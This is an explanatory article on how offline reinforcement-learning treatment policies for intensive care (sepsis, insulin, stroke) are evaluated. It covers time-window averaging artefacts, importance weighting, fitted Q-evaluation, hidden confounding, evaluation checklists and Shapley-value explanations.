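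### How averaging can reverse cause and effect

To address the window that combines a normal pressure with a vasopressor, developers can take the measurements from one window and the treatments from the next, so that a measurement made after the drug isn't mistaken for the reason for giving it. But this can make the drop in pressure that prompted the drug look like its result. If the woman's pressure averaged 75 between 4 and 8 in the morning, the processed data would describe a patient with a pressure of 75 who received norepinephrine and whose pressure then fell to 70.

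Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed that averaging readings over long windows can reverse the estimated effect of an action. They simulated something like a weight bouncing on a spring, with an action that pushed it in a known direction. The action was more likely after low readings, much as a doctor is more likely to give a vasopressor after low pressures. A model fitted at the original time steps estimated the push correctly. When they averaged the readings over windows 20 or 25 times as long, the fitted model predicted that the action would move the weight the wrong way. The error disappeared when the actions no longer depended on earlier readings. Averaging is therefore most dangerous where people react quickly to what they see, as they do in intensive care.

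Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often the order flips in real records. They used data on 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Insulin suits this because staff usually adjust the pump within minutes of a glucose reading, so the reason for a change is fairly clear.

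The team found 39,342 cases in which a glucose reading above 10 mmol per litre was followed by an increase in insulin, with a median gap of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a reading below 3.9 was followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median gap of 8 minutes. They then divided the records into windows of one to four hours and matched the insulin in each window to the average glucose in the window before.

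In more than 70% of the pairs, the glucose reading and the insulin change it prompted fell in the same time window. In all of these, high glucose appeared to result from the insulin increase it had prompted, or low glucose from the reduction. Longer windows made this more common, but the share was already high at one hour. This is because two events that are 14 minutes apart and can occur at any time fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of abnormal glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

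### A trial on simulated patients

Frost and colleagues then tested how much such data harm a policy by running each finished policy in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies before human trials.

There were 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). The team used 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. A program that had learned by trial and error in the simulator stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor. After each decision, it had to wait for a random time between ten minutes and two hours before it could change the insulin again. It generated 10 million steps of data, which the team prepared in four ways:

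- with the original decision times;
- with every ten minutes treated as a new decision, even if the insulin rate hadn't changed;
- averaged over two-hour windows;
- averaged over four-hour windows.

They trained conservative Q-learning, behavioural cloning and implicit Q-learning on each version. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning avoids overrating untried actions by learning values only from actions that occur in the data. They trained each combination of algorithm and version 50 times with different seeds, then ran the policies on the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours, stopping early if glucose became dangerously high or low.

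With the original times, both Q-learning methods did much better than the program that generated the data. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than that program, and up to 60% worse than with the original times. Two-hour windows gave results in between. When behavioural cloning learned from averaged data, nearly every run ended early because of extreme glucose levels.

The ten-minute version was less harmful, but only implicit Q-learning benefited from it, and only slightly. This version keeps events in the right order but misrepresents how often the policy can act. A policy trained as if it could correct the insulin rate after ten minutes may choose a rate that is unsafe to hold for two hours.

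Frost and colleagues also scored the policies retrospectively, as a hospital would have to. Their method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a separate model on the records to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The predictions were fairly accurate for the Q-learning policies trained on the original times or the ten-minute version. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour averages, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual returns. The team had prepared the evaluation data the same way as the training data, so an action that looked good only because of the averaging looked good in both datasets. Someone who saw only these predictions could have justified a human trial of a policy that was worse than existing care.

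The team notes several limits. The simulator describes a patient with far fewer variables than a real chart, so averaging may do more damage in the simulator than in a hospital. The waiting times were random, whereas real doctors come back sooner when a patient is getting worse. All three algorithms learn without building a model of how the patient's condition changes, and other kinds of algorithm might cope better. The team also didn't test the effects of irregular measurements. The 60% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in sepsis. The reversed order doesn't depend on the simulator, though, because the team counted cases of it in real charts.

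They recommend keeping the original decision times and using a method that allows for them. In a semi-Markov decision process, the time between decisions can vary, and the discount depends on how much time has passed. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* describes a way to adapt nearly any offline method based on Q-values to this framework. Four-hour windows are therefore a convenience that developers could give up, though training would be more complicated.

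### Four-hour steps in sepsis

Most sepsis studies use four-hour steps because the AI Clinician did. Its developers conceded in their reply to Jeter and colleagues that four hours is "quite coarse" and described it as an initial compromise between how often hospitals record data and how quickly patients change.

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They adjusted the fluid doses to the step length and otherwise kept the procedure as similar as they could. Their learning method considered only actions that doctors had chosen often enough in similar states. The reward was +100 for survival and 0 for death, so an estimated value of 95 corresponds to 95% survival. The value for the doctors' decisions was 94.1.

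They also tested each policy on data prepared with the other step lengths, so that the policies could be compared on the same data. The table shows results for their more stable set of policies, with 95% confidence intervals. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give as much information as the weighted cases used for the estimate.

| Step used in training | Value on one-hour data | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data | Effective sample size |
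|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The advantage is small, and all the intervals in each column overlap. In a second set of policies, which used a neural network to estimate what doctors would do, the results followed no consistent pattern. Any advantage of the faster policies is also unlikely to appear in the four-hour data. These data contain no measurements from within the window, so Sun and Tang had to assume that a one-hour policy would repeat its first action for all four hours.

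Shorter time steps make a policy harder to evaluate. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but with one-hour steps the effective sample size was only 26 to 50 equally weighted stays. Each extra decision gives the policy and the doctor another chance to differ, which leaves fewer stays that are useful for evaluating the policy. A developer therefore chooses between long steps, which blur the patient's course, and short ones, which leave very little data for testing the policy.

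This comparison shows that the usual four-hour step has no clear advantage in estimated survival. Four hours is mainly a convention, and a developer who follows it should have to defend it. But the comparison doesn't establish that one-hour steps are safe. Sun and Tang matched each window's measurements to the treatments in the next window, as Frost and colleagues did, so many of their one-hour windows may contain the same reversals. If so, the test data contain them too, and the estimates wouldn't reveal the problem.

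### What the doctor knows and the record lacks

Even with exact times, the policy's data would still leave out the woman's mottled knees. Doctors notice that a patient is grey, confused or struggling for breath, often before the measurements change much. They also know whether the patient has refused further treatment and whether a surgeon is about to operate on the source of the infection. Some of this is in the written notes, but nobody writes down the rest.

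The reason for not giving a drug is especially likely to be missing. In the data, a vasopressor dose of zero can mean that the patient didn't need the drug, that the doctor decided against it because of a side effect, that the pump was late, or that the patient got the drug and nobody recorded it. Liu and colleagues warn that missing treatment data make the doctor appear to have chosen a lower level of treatment.

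One example is a patient that Jeter and colleagues cited in their criticism of the AI Clinician. Their rebuilt version of the system left the patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the real doctors had also tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, with little or no increase in vasopressor. They called this "a very unusual decision", said that external factors most probably explained it, and suggested that the patient might not belong in the training data.

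Nobody in the exchange knew what those factors were. Suppose another policy had recommended a large dose of vasopressor for this patient. The state could be identical in four situations, and the recommendation would be right in only one of them. If the family and doctors had agreed to stop escalating treatment, the policy would be optimizing for the wrong goal. If the pressure sensor was reading too low, the dose would be unnecessary. If the drug was already cutting off blood to the patient's fingers, more of it would be dangerous. The recommendation would be right if the doctors had simply made a mistake.

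A count of disagreements between doctors and a policy is therefore weak evidence of who was right. It combines disagreements caused by the doctors' errors, by the policy's errors, by good decisions that doctors based on information outside the state, and by the preprocessing. The information missing from the state also biases estimates of how well the policy would do.

The policy's picture of the patient can also make the doctors look less skilled than they are. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and doctors give a vasopressor to the 20 who look sickest. The behaviour policy then gives every patient in that state a 20% chance of receiving the drug, as if the doctors had chosen at random. Liu and colleagues conclude that doctors with better information would probably get better results than the learned policy, even where the learned policy has the higher estimated value.

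### What a reviewer would need to know about the state

No state can contain everything, so a reviewer needs to know which omissions matter. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives an exact answer for a single decision. It uses the ratio of the probability that the target policy would choose an action for a patient to the probability that the doctors would choose it. Patients can share a state without making the policy's value ambiguous only if this ratio is the same for all of them, for every action the policy might take.

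Suppose 100 patients share a state, and 20 have mottled skin. Doctors gave a vasopressor to 16 of these 20 and to 16 of the other 80. The new policy would give it to everyone, so the ratio of its probability of treatment to the doctors' is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 for the mottled patients and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for the rest. Of the 32 patients who got the drug, 16 survived. If the survivors were all mottled, the data suggest that 20 of the 100 would survive with everyone treated. If none of them were, the estimate is 80. We could tell which is true by recording whether each patient had mottled skin, but not by collecting more records without that variable.

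In 24 tests on data from a recommendation system, Lee and colleagues added a label with up to 64 categories to each reduced record, which cut the ambiguity in comparisons between policies by a median of 93%. Developers may therefore be able to keep the important distinctions without releasing whole charts. But the method requires knowing how past decisions depended on the full history. The operator of a recommendation system can look that up in its own software, but a hospital has to estimate it from the charts, and can't estimate the influence of anything the charts omit.

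The checks by Frost and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are easier for a hospital to use. Together with the losses at each step, they suggest what developers should hand over:

| Step | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Selecting variables | The source and unit of each variable, and a list of what doctors use that the state lacks |
| Filling gaps | Whether each value is a measurement, how old it is, and when the doctor could have seen it |
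| Averaging | The window length, the type of summary, which measurements go with which treatments, and how often a treatment and its trigger share a window |
| Clustering | Typical patients in each group, how much they vary, and whether doctors treated recognisable kinds of patient within it differently |
| Encoding | The trained network, and a test of how well its output preserves important measurements and trends |

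The reviewer also needs the original times and the code to trace one patient from the chart to the state and compare the two. The AI Clinician's developers have published their code and database queries, and researchers can apply for access to the Boston data, so an outsider can do much of this for their system.

None of this would explain the patient whose pressure stayed at 50 for ten hours. Someone would have had to record the reason at the time. A hospital that expects to audit a treatment policy could start now to give doctors a quick, structured way to record limits on treatment and their reasons for withholding a drug.

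## Why recorded outcomes cannot settle whether a policy is good

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. A hospital could accept an unexplained treatment policy for a similar reason if its old charts showed that the policy would save lives. But the outcomes in those charts followed the doctors' decisions, and the hospital wants to know what would have happened under the policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates this, either by reweighting the patients or by modelling what would have happened to them.

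### Importance weighting

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of them, and the target policy would give it to everyone. The 20 treated patients have to stand in for all 100, so each counts five times. In general, a patient's weight is the target policy's probability of choosing the action the patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it.

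The same idea works for a whole stay. The probability of a particular course of illness and treatment is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the action and of the state that follows it. With b for the doctors and π for the target policy:

Doctors: P(s₁) · b(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · b(a₂ | s₂) · …

Target policy: P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

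If we divide the target policy's line by the doctors' line, every P cancels, because patients respond to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. This leaves the patient's weight over T decisions:

w = π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)

The policy's estimated value is the average of w · G over all patients, where G is a patient's total discounted reward. Calculating it requires the doctors' probabilities of choosing each action, but not a model of the disease. The estimate is correct on average if those probabilities are right and the doctors sometimes took each action the policy might take.

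A single patient with a huge weight can push this average far outside the possible range of outcomes. Many studies therefore divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ w · G / Σ w

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) lists this version, weighted importance sampling, among three standard measures, and the AI Clinician's developers used it too. It keeps the estimate within range but introduces some bias. If only one patient has any weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

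### How few patients count

Many policies recommend exactly one action in each state. If the doctor took a different action even once, the patient's weight is zero. Suppose each patient has 18 decisions, as in the longest AI Clinician records, and the doctor matches the policy with the same probability every time.

| Chance of a match at each decision | Chance of matching all 18 times | Patients left out of 10,000 |
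|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 3,972 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 1,501 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004% | 0.04 |

If the probability of a match at each decision is 0.5, a hospital would need about 262,000 patients to expect one whose treatment matched the policy throughout. Even 0.8 is high for a policy meant to improve on the doctors' decisions. In almost a third of the AI Clinician's states, doctors chose the recommended action less than 5% of the time.

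Patients with shorter stays are more likely to match the policy throughout. In the sepsis data that Spear and colleagues used, the median patient had 13 decisions, and with a 0.8 chance of a match at each decision, about 550 of 10,000 such patients would match throughout. Short stays are therefore overrepresented among the matching patients, and they provide little evidence of how the policy would manage a long illness.

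The 180 patients in the table all have the same weight, about 56. Real weights vary, because doctors are more predictable in some states than in others. The effective sample size takes this into account:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

With 180 equal weights, the effective sample size is 180. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 4, because that one patient has about half of the total weight.

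*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for 500 held-out patients, both for a policy based on learned Q-values and for one that chose treatments at random. Under the learned policy, one patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500, even though the ratio for any single decision was capped at 20. A weighted estimate of that policy's value would depend almost entirely on that patient's outcome.

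The doctors' own behaviour had an effective sample size of 500, since every weight was 1. A policy can therefore get a reliable score by imitating the doctors, but then it can't improve on them much. A policy that departs further from what they did might gain more, but the charts provide less evidence of how well it would work. Some tree-shaped policies keep larger effective samples, but the same trade-off applies to them.

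The weights also depend on how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment, which a hospital has to estimate. If each estimate is 10% too low, the weight after 18 decisions is 6.7 times too large. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of research on learned treatment policies, found that the model of the doctors' choices made its largest errors where it predicted small probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Recalibrating the model, a common remedy, made the largest weights even larger.

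### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights by training a second model to predict the total reward under the target policy. It uses each recorded step separately, with the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For every step, the model learns to predict

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

This is the Bellman equation, except that it uses the action π(s′) that the target policy would take in the next state instead of the best action there. The program repeatedly fits the model and uses its predictions to compute the targets for the next fit. At the end, it averages the predicted values over the patients' starting states, with the policy choosing the first action.

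A patient whose doctor departed from the policy once still contributes every other step, so the method uses far more of the data. But if doctors rarely gave the policy's dose in state s′, the model has to extrapolate Q(s′, π(s′)) from other patients and other doses. The program that learned the policy did the same kind of extrapolation, with the same definition of the state, the same reward and often a similar network. An error that led the policy to recommend a dose can therefore also lead the evaluation to rate that dose highly.

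In the earlier example, all four patients who received the rare dose survived by luck. If the evaluation uses the charts the policy learned from, those four survivors count in the policy's favour again. New charts would remove this luck, but they would still contain any error that recording or preprocessing introduces every time. Long time windows caused this kind of error in the evaluation of the insulin policies.

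Fitted Q-evaluation is still much better than trusting the policy's own Q-values. In a study of stroke treatment, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that those values were 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted Q-evaluation results across about 450 training runs. Rhee also cites an experiment in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies almost in their true order, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the policies' own Q-values. But ranking policies correctly is easier than showing that one of them is better than the doctors.

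Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a model and are accurate if either one is right, but in hospital data both may be wrong. Zhao advises treating agreement between different methods as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions about what the records contain. Methods that agree may therefore share an error, although disagreement does show that at least one is wrong.

### Random doses that outscored the doctors

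A simple way to test an evaluation method is to give it a policy that everyone knows is bad. In 2024, Luo and colleagues did this with the Boston sepsis data, comparing ten policies that included random doses, no drugs, and the maximum dose of both drugs for everyone. They used nine measures, thirteen groups of patients, three rewards and five runs each, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

The table shows some results for a reward based on vital signs and death, where values closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual decisions scored −4.39.

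| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random doses scored higher than the doctors' doses and both learned policies in the table under weighted importance sampling. The doubly robust estimate ranked giving every patient the maximum doses second among the ten policies, ahead of both learned policies. Nobody would act on that ranking, but the same calculation produced the learned policies' scores, and a reader who saw only those scores might well have believed them.

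When the reward depended only on survival, however, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones. This work is two years old, but newer learning algorithms don't fix the problem, which lies in the scoring. The effective sample sizes of 1.0 in the 2026 sepsis study come from the same difficulty.

Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies, such as random dosing, in every study. An auditor could ask for this with little extra work. If random dosing scores higher than the doctors, the learned policy's score can't be trusted either. If it doesn't, the evaluation method may still be unreliable, because this test is very easy to pass.

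### Hidden confounding

All these methods assume that patients in the same state are comparable whatever treatment they received. *Hidden confounding* breaks this assumption when a factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome is missing from the state.

Suppose 1,000 patients share a state, and 200 of them are grey and confused. Their doctors can see this, but the state doesn't include it. Suppose also that a vasopressor raises every patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, and that the doctors mostly give it to the patients who look worst.

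| Patients | Number | Given a vasopressor | Survival with it | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey and confused | 200 | 160 | 40% | 30% |
| Others | 800 | 80 | 90% | 80% |

Of the 240 treated patients, 136 (57%) survive, compared with 588 of the 760 untreated patients (77%). An evaluation that uses only the shared state estimates 57% survival for a policy that treats everyone and 77% for a policy that treats no one. The true figures are 80% and 70%, so the hospital would choose the worse policy.

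Importance weighting gives all 240 treated patients the same weight, so the effective sample size is 240, which looks adequate, and the estimate is still 57%. Fitted Q-evaluation learns the same average. The proof by Lee and colleagues implies that a million more patients would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be wrong.

The error can also make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors withhold a drug from patients who have asked for comfort care only, and the state doesn't record that request, the drug will look as if it saves lives.

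### Covariate balance in sepsis data

A randomised trial makes its treatment groups alike on average before treatment begins. Importance weights are supposed to do the same for patients in past medical records. Even if sicker patients received vasopressors more often, the treated and untreated groups should have about the same average lactate, age and blood pressure after weighting. Epidemiologists call this covariate balance and check it routinely. Spear and colleagues found no such check in the published work on learned policies for sepsis or for taking patients off ventilators.

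They ran it on the usual sepsis data, with up to 18 steps and 25 actions. They trained a model to predict the doctors' choices, used it to compute the weights, and compared patients who had received different sequences of doses. On the test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. After that, it usually made them less alike. When the team ignored vasopressors and used only the five fluid levels, the improvement lasted four steps. With all 25 actions, there are 390,625 possible sequences after four steps, far more than there are patients.

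The result has two possible explanations. The model of the doctors' choices may be wrong, either because it has the wrong form or because the doctors used information that it lacks, which would bias any estimates that rely on it. Alternatively, the model may be adequate, but the weights vary so much over long sequences that the balance check stops working. Spear and colleagues can't tell which is true, and conclude that the existing studies can't be considered statistically robust in either case. The second explanation would give a hospital little reassurance, because any weighted estimate of the policy's value uses the same weights.

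Two standard remedies for extreme weights make the check misleading. One is to cap the weights, but over a long sequence nearly every patient reaches the cap, so the weights become equal and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. The other is to divide the weights by their total, which has much the same effect once very few patients share a sequence. In both cases, balance seems to hold at later steps even though the weights no longer affect the comparison. A reviewer should therefore also ask for the results with the original weights.

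Even good balance would be limited evidence, because nobody can check it for a variable that isn't in the data. The weights could balance lactate, age and blood pressure perfectly at all 18 steps and still leave the grey and confused patients unevenly divided.

### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Even a measured variable can distort an evaluation through the reward. Rhee studied drugs that prevent blood clots, using a South Korean registry of 129,033 patients with strokes caused by a blocked artery. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six drug combinations early in the hospital stay and again at discharge.

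The outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). The reward was minus one sixth of this score, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for an almost complete recovery. Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation because importance weighting left an effective sample size of about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, which was far too small for a reliable estimate.

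At first the policy seemed to do slightly better than the doctors. Its estimated advantage in reward was +0.0069, just significant at p = 0.048. With an added penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the advantage rose to +0.0101, with p = 0.0002. Rhee then calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. The E-value was a risk ratio of about 18 for each link, and few hidden factors are that strong. By the p-value and the E-value, the finding was solid, but the effect was small. Doctors regard one point on the Rankin scale as the smallest difference that matters to patients. One point corresponds to 0.167 in reward, and the advantage of +0.0101 was 6% of that.

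The reward was the weak point because it largely measured how ill the patients had been on arrival. A patient who arrives with a massive stroke will probably score badly three months later, whichever drug they receive, and a model that used only information from before treatment could explain 70% of the variation in the scores. Sicker patients also received more intensive treatment, so the effects of severity could appear in the evaluation as effects of the drugs.

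To remove the effect of severity, Rhee replaced each patient's score with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who scores 3 has done better than expected, while a patient with a predicted score of 1 who scores 1 has done as expected. This changed the policy's advantage from +0.0101 to −0.0065. Correcting the penalty for early worsening in the same way raised it to +0.0025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to +0.007. In 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, the correction reduced the advantage from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

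In principle, subtracting the prediction should not have changed the comparison between the policy and the doctors' decisions. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting it shifts both values by the same amount. If the estimated difference between them changes, the evaluation probably had not separated the effects of severity from those of treatment. But the corrected reward also dropped the separate terms for death and good recovery, so part of the change may come from the slightly different goal.

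Rhee estimates that the correction could also remove up to 27% of a real benefit. About 98% of the variables were practically the same at both decisions, so the study came close to testing a single decision and provides little evidence about long sequences. The hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore better evidence of how a false gain can arise than of whether learned policies could help stroke patients elsewhere.

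Rhee turned the analysis into a six-step checklist:

| Step | What to check | Result for the stroke policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the policy's own Q-values if they are at least twice as large | Own Q-values 5–131 times as large |
| 2 | Effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients | 0.21% |
| 3 | Only a very strong hidden factor could explain the gain | Passed for the larger gain |
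| 4 | The gain survives when predicted prognosis is subtracted from the reward | No |
| 5 | Methods from outside reinforcement learning agree | No significant reduction in repeat strokes on any treatment |
| 6 | The results are stable across subgroups and hospitals | Only in part |

Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers, including the original AI Clinician study. None reported fitted Q-evaluation or any of the last three steps. The second step would also rule out importance weighting for many newer policies, such as Sun and Tang's sepsis policies, which reached 6% at most.

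The checklist comes from experience with one registry, and Rhee notes that others still have to validate it. A policy could also pass every step and score well because of a hidden factor. The third step shows how strong such a factor would have to be, but someone who knows the hospital still has to judge whether one that strong exists.

### Intervals for treatments that doctors rarely gave

If a policy recommends a treatment that doctors almost never gave, old charts contain almost no information about it. Whoever evaluates the policy has to make an assumption about that treatment's value, and the assumption can determine the result of the evaluation.

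*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) demonstrates this with ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit that other researchers built from MIMIC-III to compare learning methods. It has 713 states and 25 actions, or 17,825 combinations, and doctors used only 2,238 of these more than 20 times. For the rest, the benchmark assumes the action works like the average of the well-documented actions in the same state, though its software can instead assume that the patient dies. A policy that treats patients at random has a survival rate of 78% under the averaging rule, the same as the doctors, but 1% under the death rule.

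Alif and colleagues propose reporting both figures as an interval. Death is the worst possible outcome, so the death rule gives a true lower limit. The averaging rule gives an upper limit if rare treatments are no better than the common ones, an assumption they call no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, the upper limit is higher and is calculated as if every rare treatment saves the patient. One policy counts as better than another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit.

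| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | If they are average | If they always save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-documented actions | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The intervals do not support ranking conservative Q-learning above the doctors, although the averaging rule would put it slightly ahead. Without the assumption about hidden benefit, none of the 19 policies in this comparison is certain to beat the doctors, or even random treatment.

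In a larger set of policies, Alif and colleagues compared every pair in which at least one policy might choose a poorly documented action. They could settle 6.6% of these comparisons from the data without the assumption and 46.3% with it. The assumption is hard to accept in this field, because one of the main hopes for a learned policy is that it will find a treatment doctors use too rarely.

The proposal has four steps:

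- For each policy, report the interval, the higher limit without the assumption, and the chance that the policy takes a poorly documented action.
- Separate the comparisons that always hold from those that need the assumption, and state how much hidden benefit would overturn them.
- Publish both rules and the number of times each action occurs in each state.
- Estimate errors from limited data and from the definition of the state separately.

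The last step matters because the intervals cover only the uncertainty about rare treatments. They don't cover errors in the estimated effects of common treatments, or errors caused by leaving facts about the patient out of the state. The team tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, for whom it knew the true values. When the program had to estimate the effects of common treatments from 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays, about one in ten supposedly settled comparisons was wrong. When the team also removed the patients' diabetes status from the state, 43.7% were wrong.

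### Asking doctors about the records that matter most

Sometimes an estimate depends heavily on a few records, and then a doctor can simply look at them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. A transition is one step in a patient's record, from a state and a treatment to the next state. Its influence is the change in the policy's estimated value when that step is removed, as a share of the estimate:

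influence of step j = |value without step j − value with all steps| / |value with all steps|

Repeating the evaluation for every step would take far too long, so the team derived formulas that give each step's influence exactly for some types of fitted Q-evaluation and for importance weighting. The program flags any step whose influence exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5%, and a doctor decides whether it shows a plausible response to treatment.

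The team tried this on intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patients. Of 6,863 steps in the evaluation data, the program flagged six. In one, which had an influence of 29%, the patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged and nobody had treated it. An intensive care doctor reviewed the surrounding hours and found that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after. The doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip. When the team replaced the reading with the last normal value and reran the evaluation, the program no longer flagged the step.

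In another flagged step, a patient suddenly became less conscious and their blood pressure fell, but treatment appeared only in the next time step. The doctor thought someone had recorded the wrong time. Moving the treatment one step earlier removed the problem.

This is a good use of a doctor's time, because nobody could read all 6,863 steps, and a statistician looking only at the numbers might not have known that an alert patient with normal urine output was probably not in shock. The method can also show that an evaluation is impossible. If an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, the estimate has no data to continue from. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the method gave this warning when the estimate was 38% off.

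A flag doesn't always mean an error. The program flagged several steps in each of two other simulations. In one, the flagged steps were typical responses to chemotherapy, and the estimate was 8% off. In the other, they came from highly unusual patients, and the estimate was 23% off. The program can't distinguish these cases, so a doctor has to review the flagged steps. Ideally, the doctor wouldn't know whether a correction will raise or lower the policy's score, since it is easy to find reasons to discard a patient whose data gives an unwanted result.

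Which patients are influential also depends on how the hospital calculates the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues found that three forms of importance weighting identified different influential patients in the same data. In the sepsis study with an effective sample size of 1.0, one patient would have almost all the influence. A doctor could confirm that this patient's chart is accurate, but the estimate would still depend almost entirely on one patient.

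The method works best for isolated faults, such as a wrong reading or a misplaced time. It is poor at finding an error spread over many records, because removing any one record changes the estimate very little. In the example of the grey and confused patients, removing any one of the 240 treated patients changes the estimated survival of 57% by at most a quarter of a percentage point. This influence of about 0.4% is below the 5% threshold, so the program would flag nobody. Every chart a doctor chose to read would be accurate, but the estimate would still be 23 points too low.

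## Explanations added to a trained policy

A reviewer who can't trust a policy's estimated value may want to judge the reasons for its recommendations instead. Developers can add explanations to a trained policy without changing what it recommends, and they mostly use four kinds.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The policy and the patient's state, with some measurements hidden | A number for each measurement | How much did each measurement add to this score? |
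| Attention weights | Weights that the network computes for its own use | Each measurement's share of the total weight | Which measurements did this part of the network weight most? |
| Past cases | The patient's state and the training records | A few earlier patients | Who was like this patient, or which records led to this advice? |
| Counterfactual | The policy, or a model of the patient, with one thing changed | "Had lactate been lower, the advice would have been fluids" | What would have changed the advice, or the outcome? |

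Some newer systems also use a language model to write the reasons in prose. All of these methods start from the state, so their explanations cannot include anything it leaves out, such as a patient's mottled knees.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a policy's score among the measurements that went into it. The method with the firmest mathematical basis uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Here the measurements are the players. The share of measurement i is

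φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

Here n is the number of measurements, C is a group of them that doesn't include i, |C| is the number in the group, and v(C) is the score when the program is given only the measurements in C. The sum runs over all such groups. It equals the change in score when measurement i is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the measurements one at a time.

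Suppose the program scores a vasopressor at 10 when it receives neither blood pressure nor lactate, 30 with blood pressure alone, 20 with lactate alone and 60 with both.

| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Lactate first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The shares add up to 50, which is the full rise from 10 to 60. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) restates the classic proof that only this division meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole change. A measurement that never changes the score must get a share of zero. Two measurements that always change the score equally must get equal shares. Adding or subtracting two scores must add or subtract their shares in the same way.

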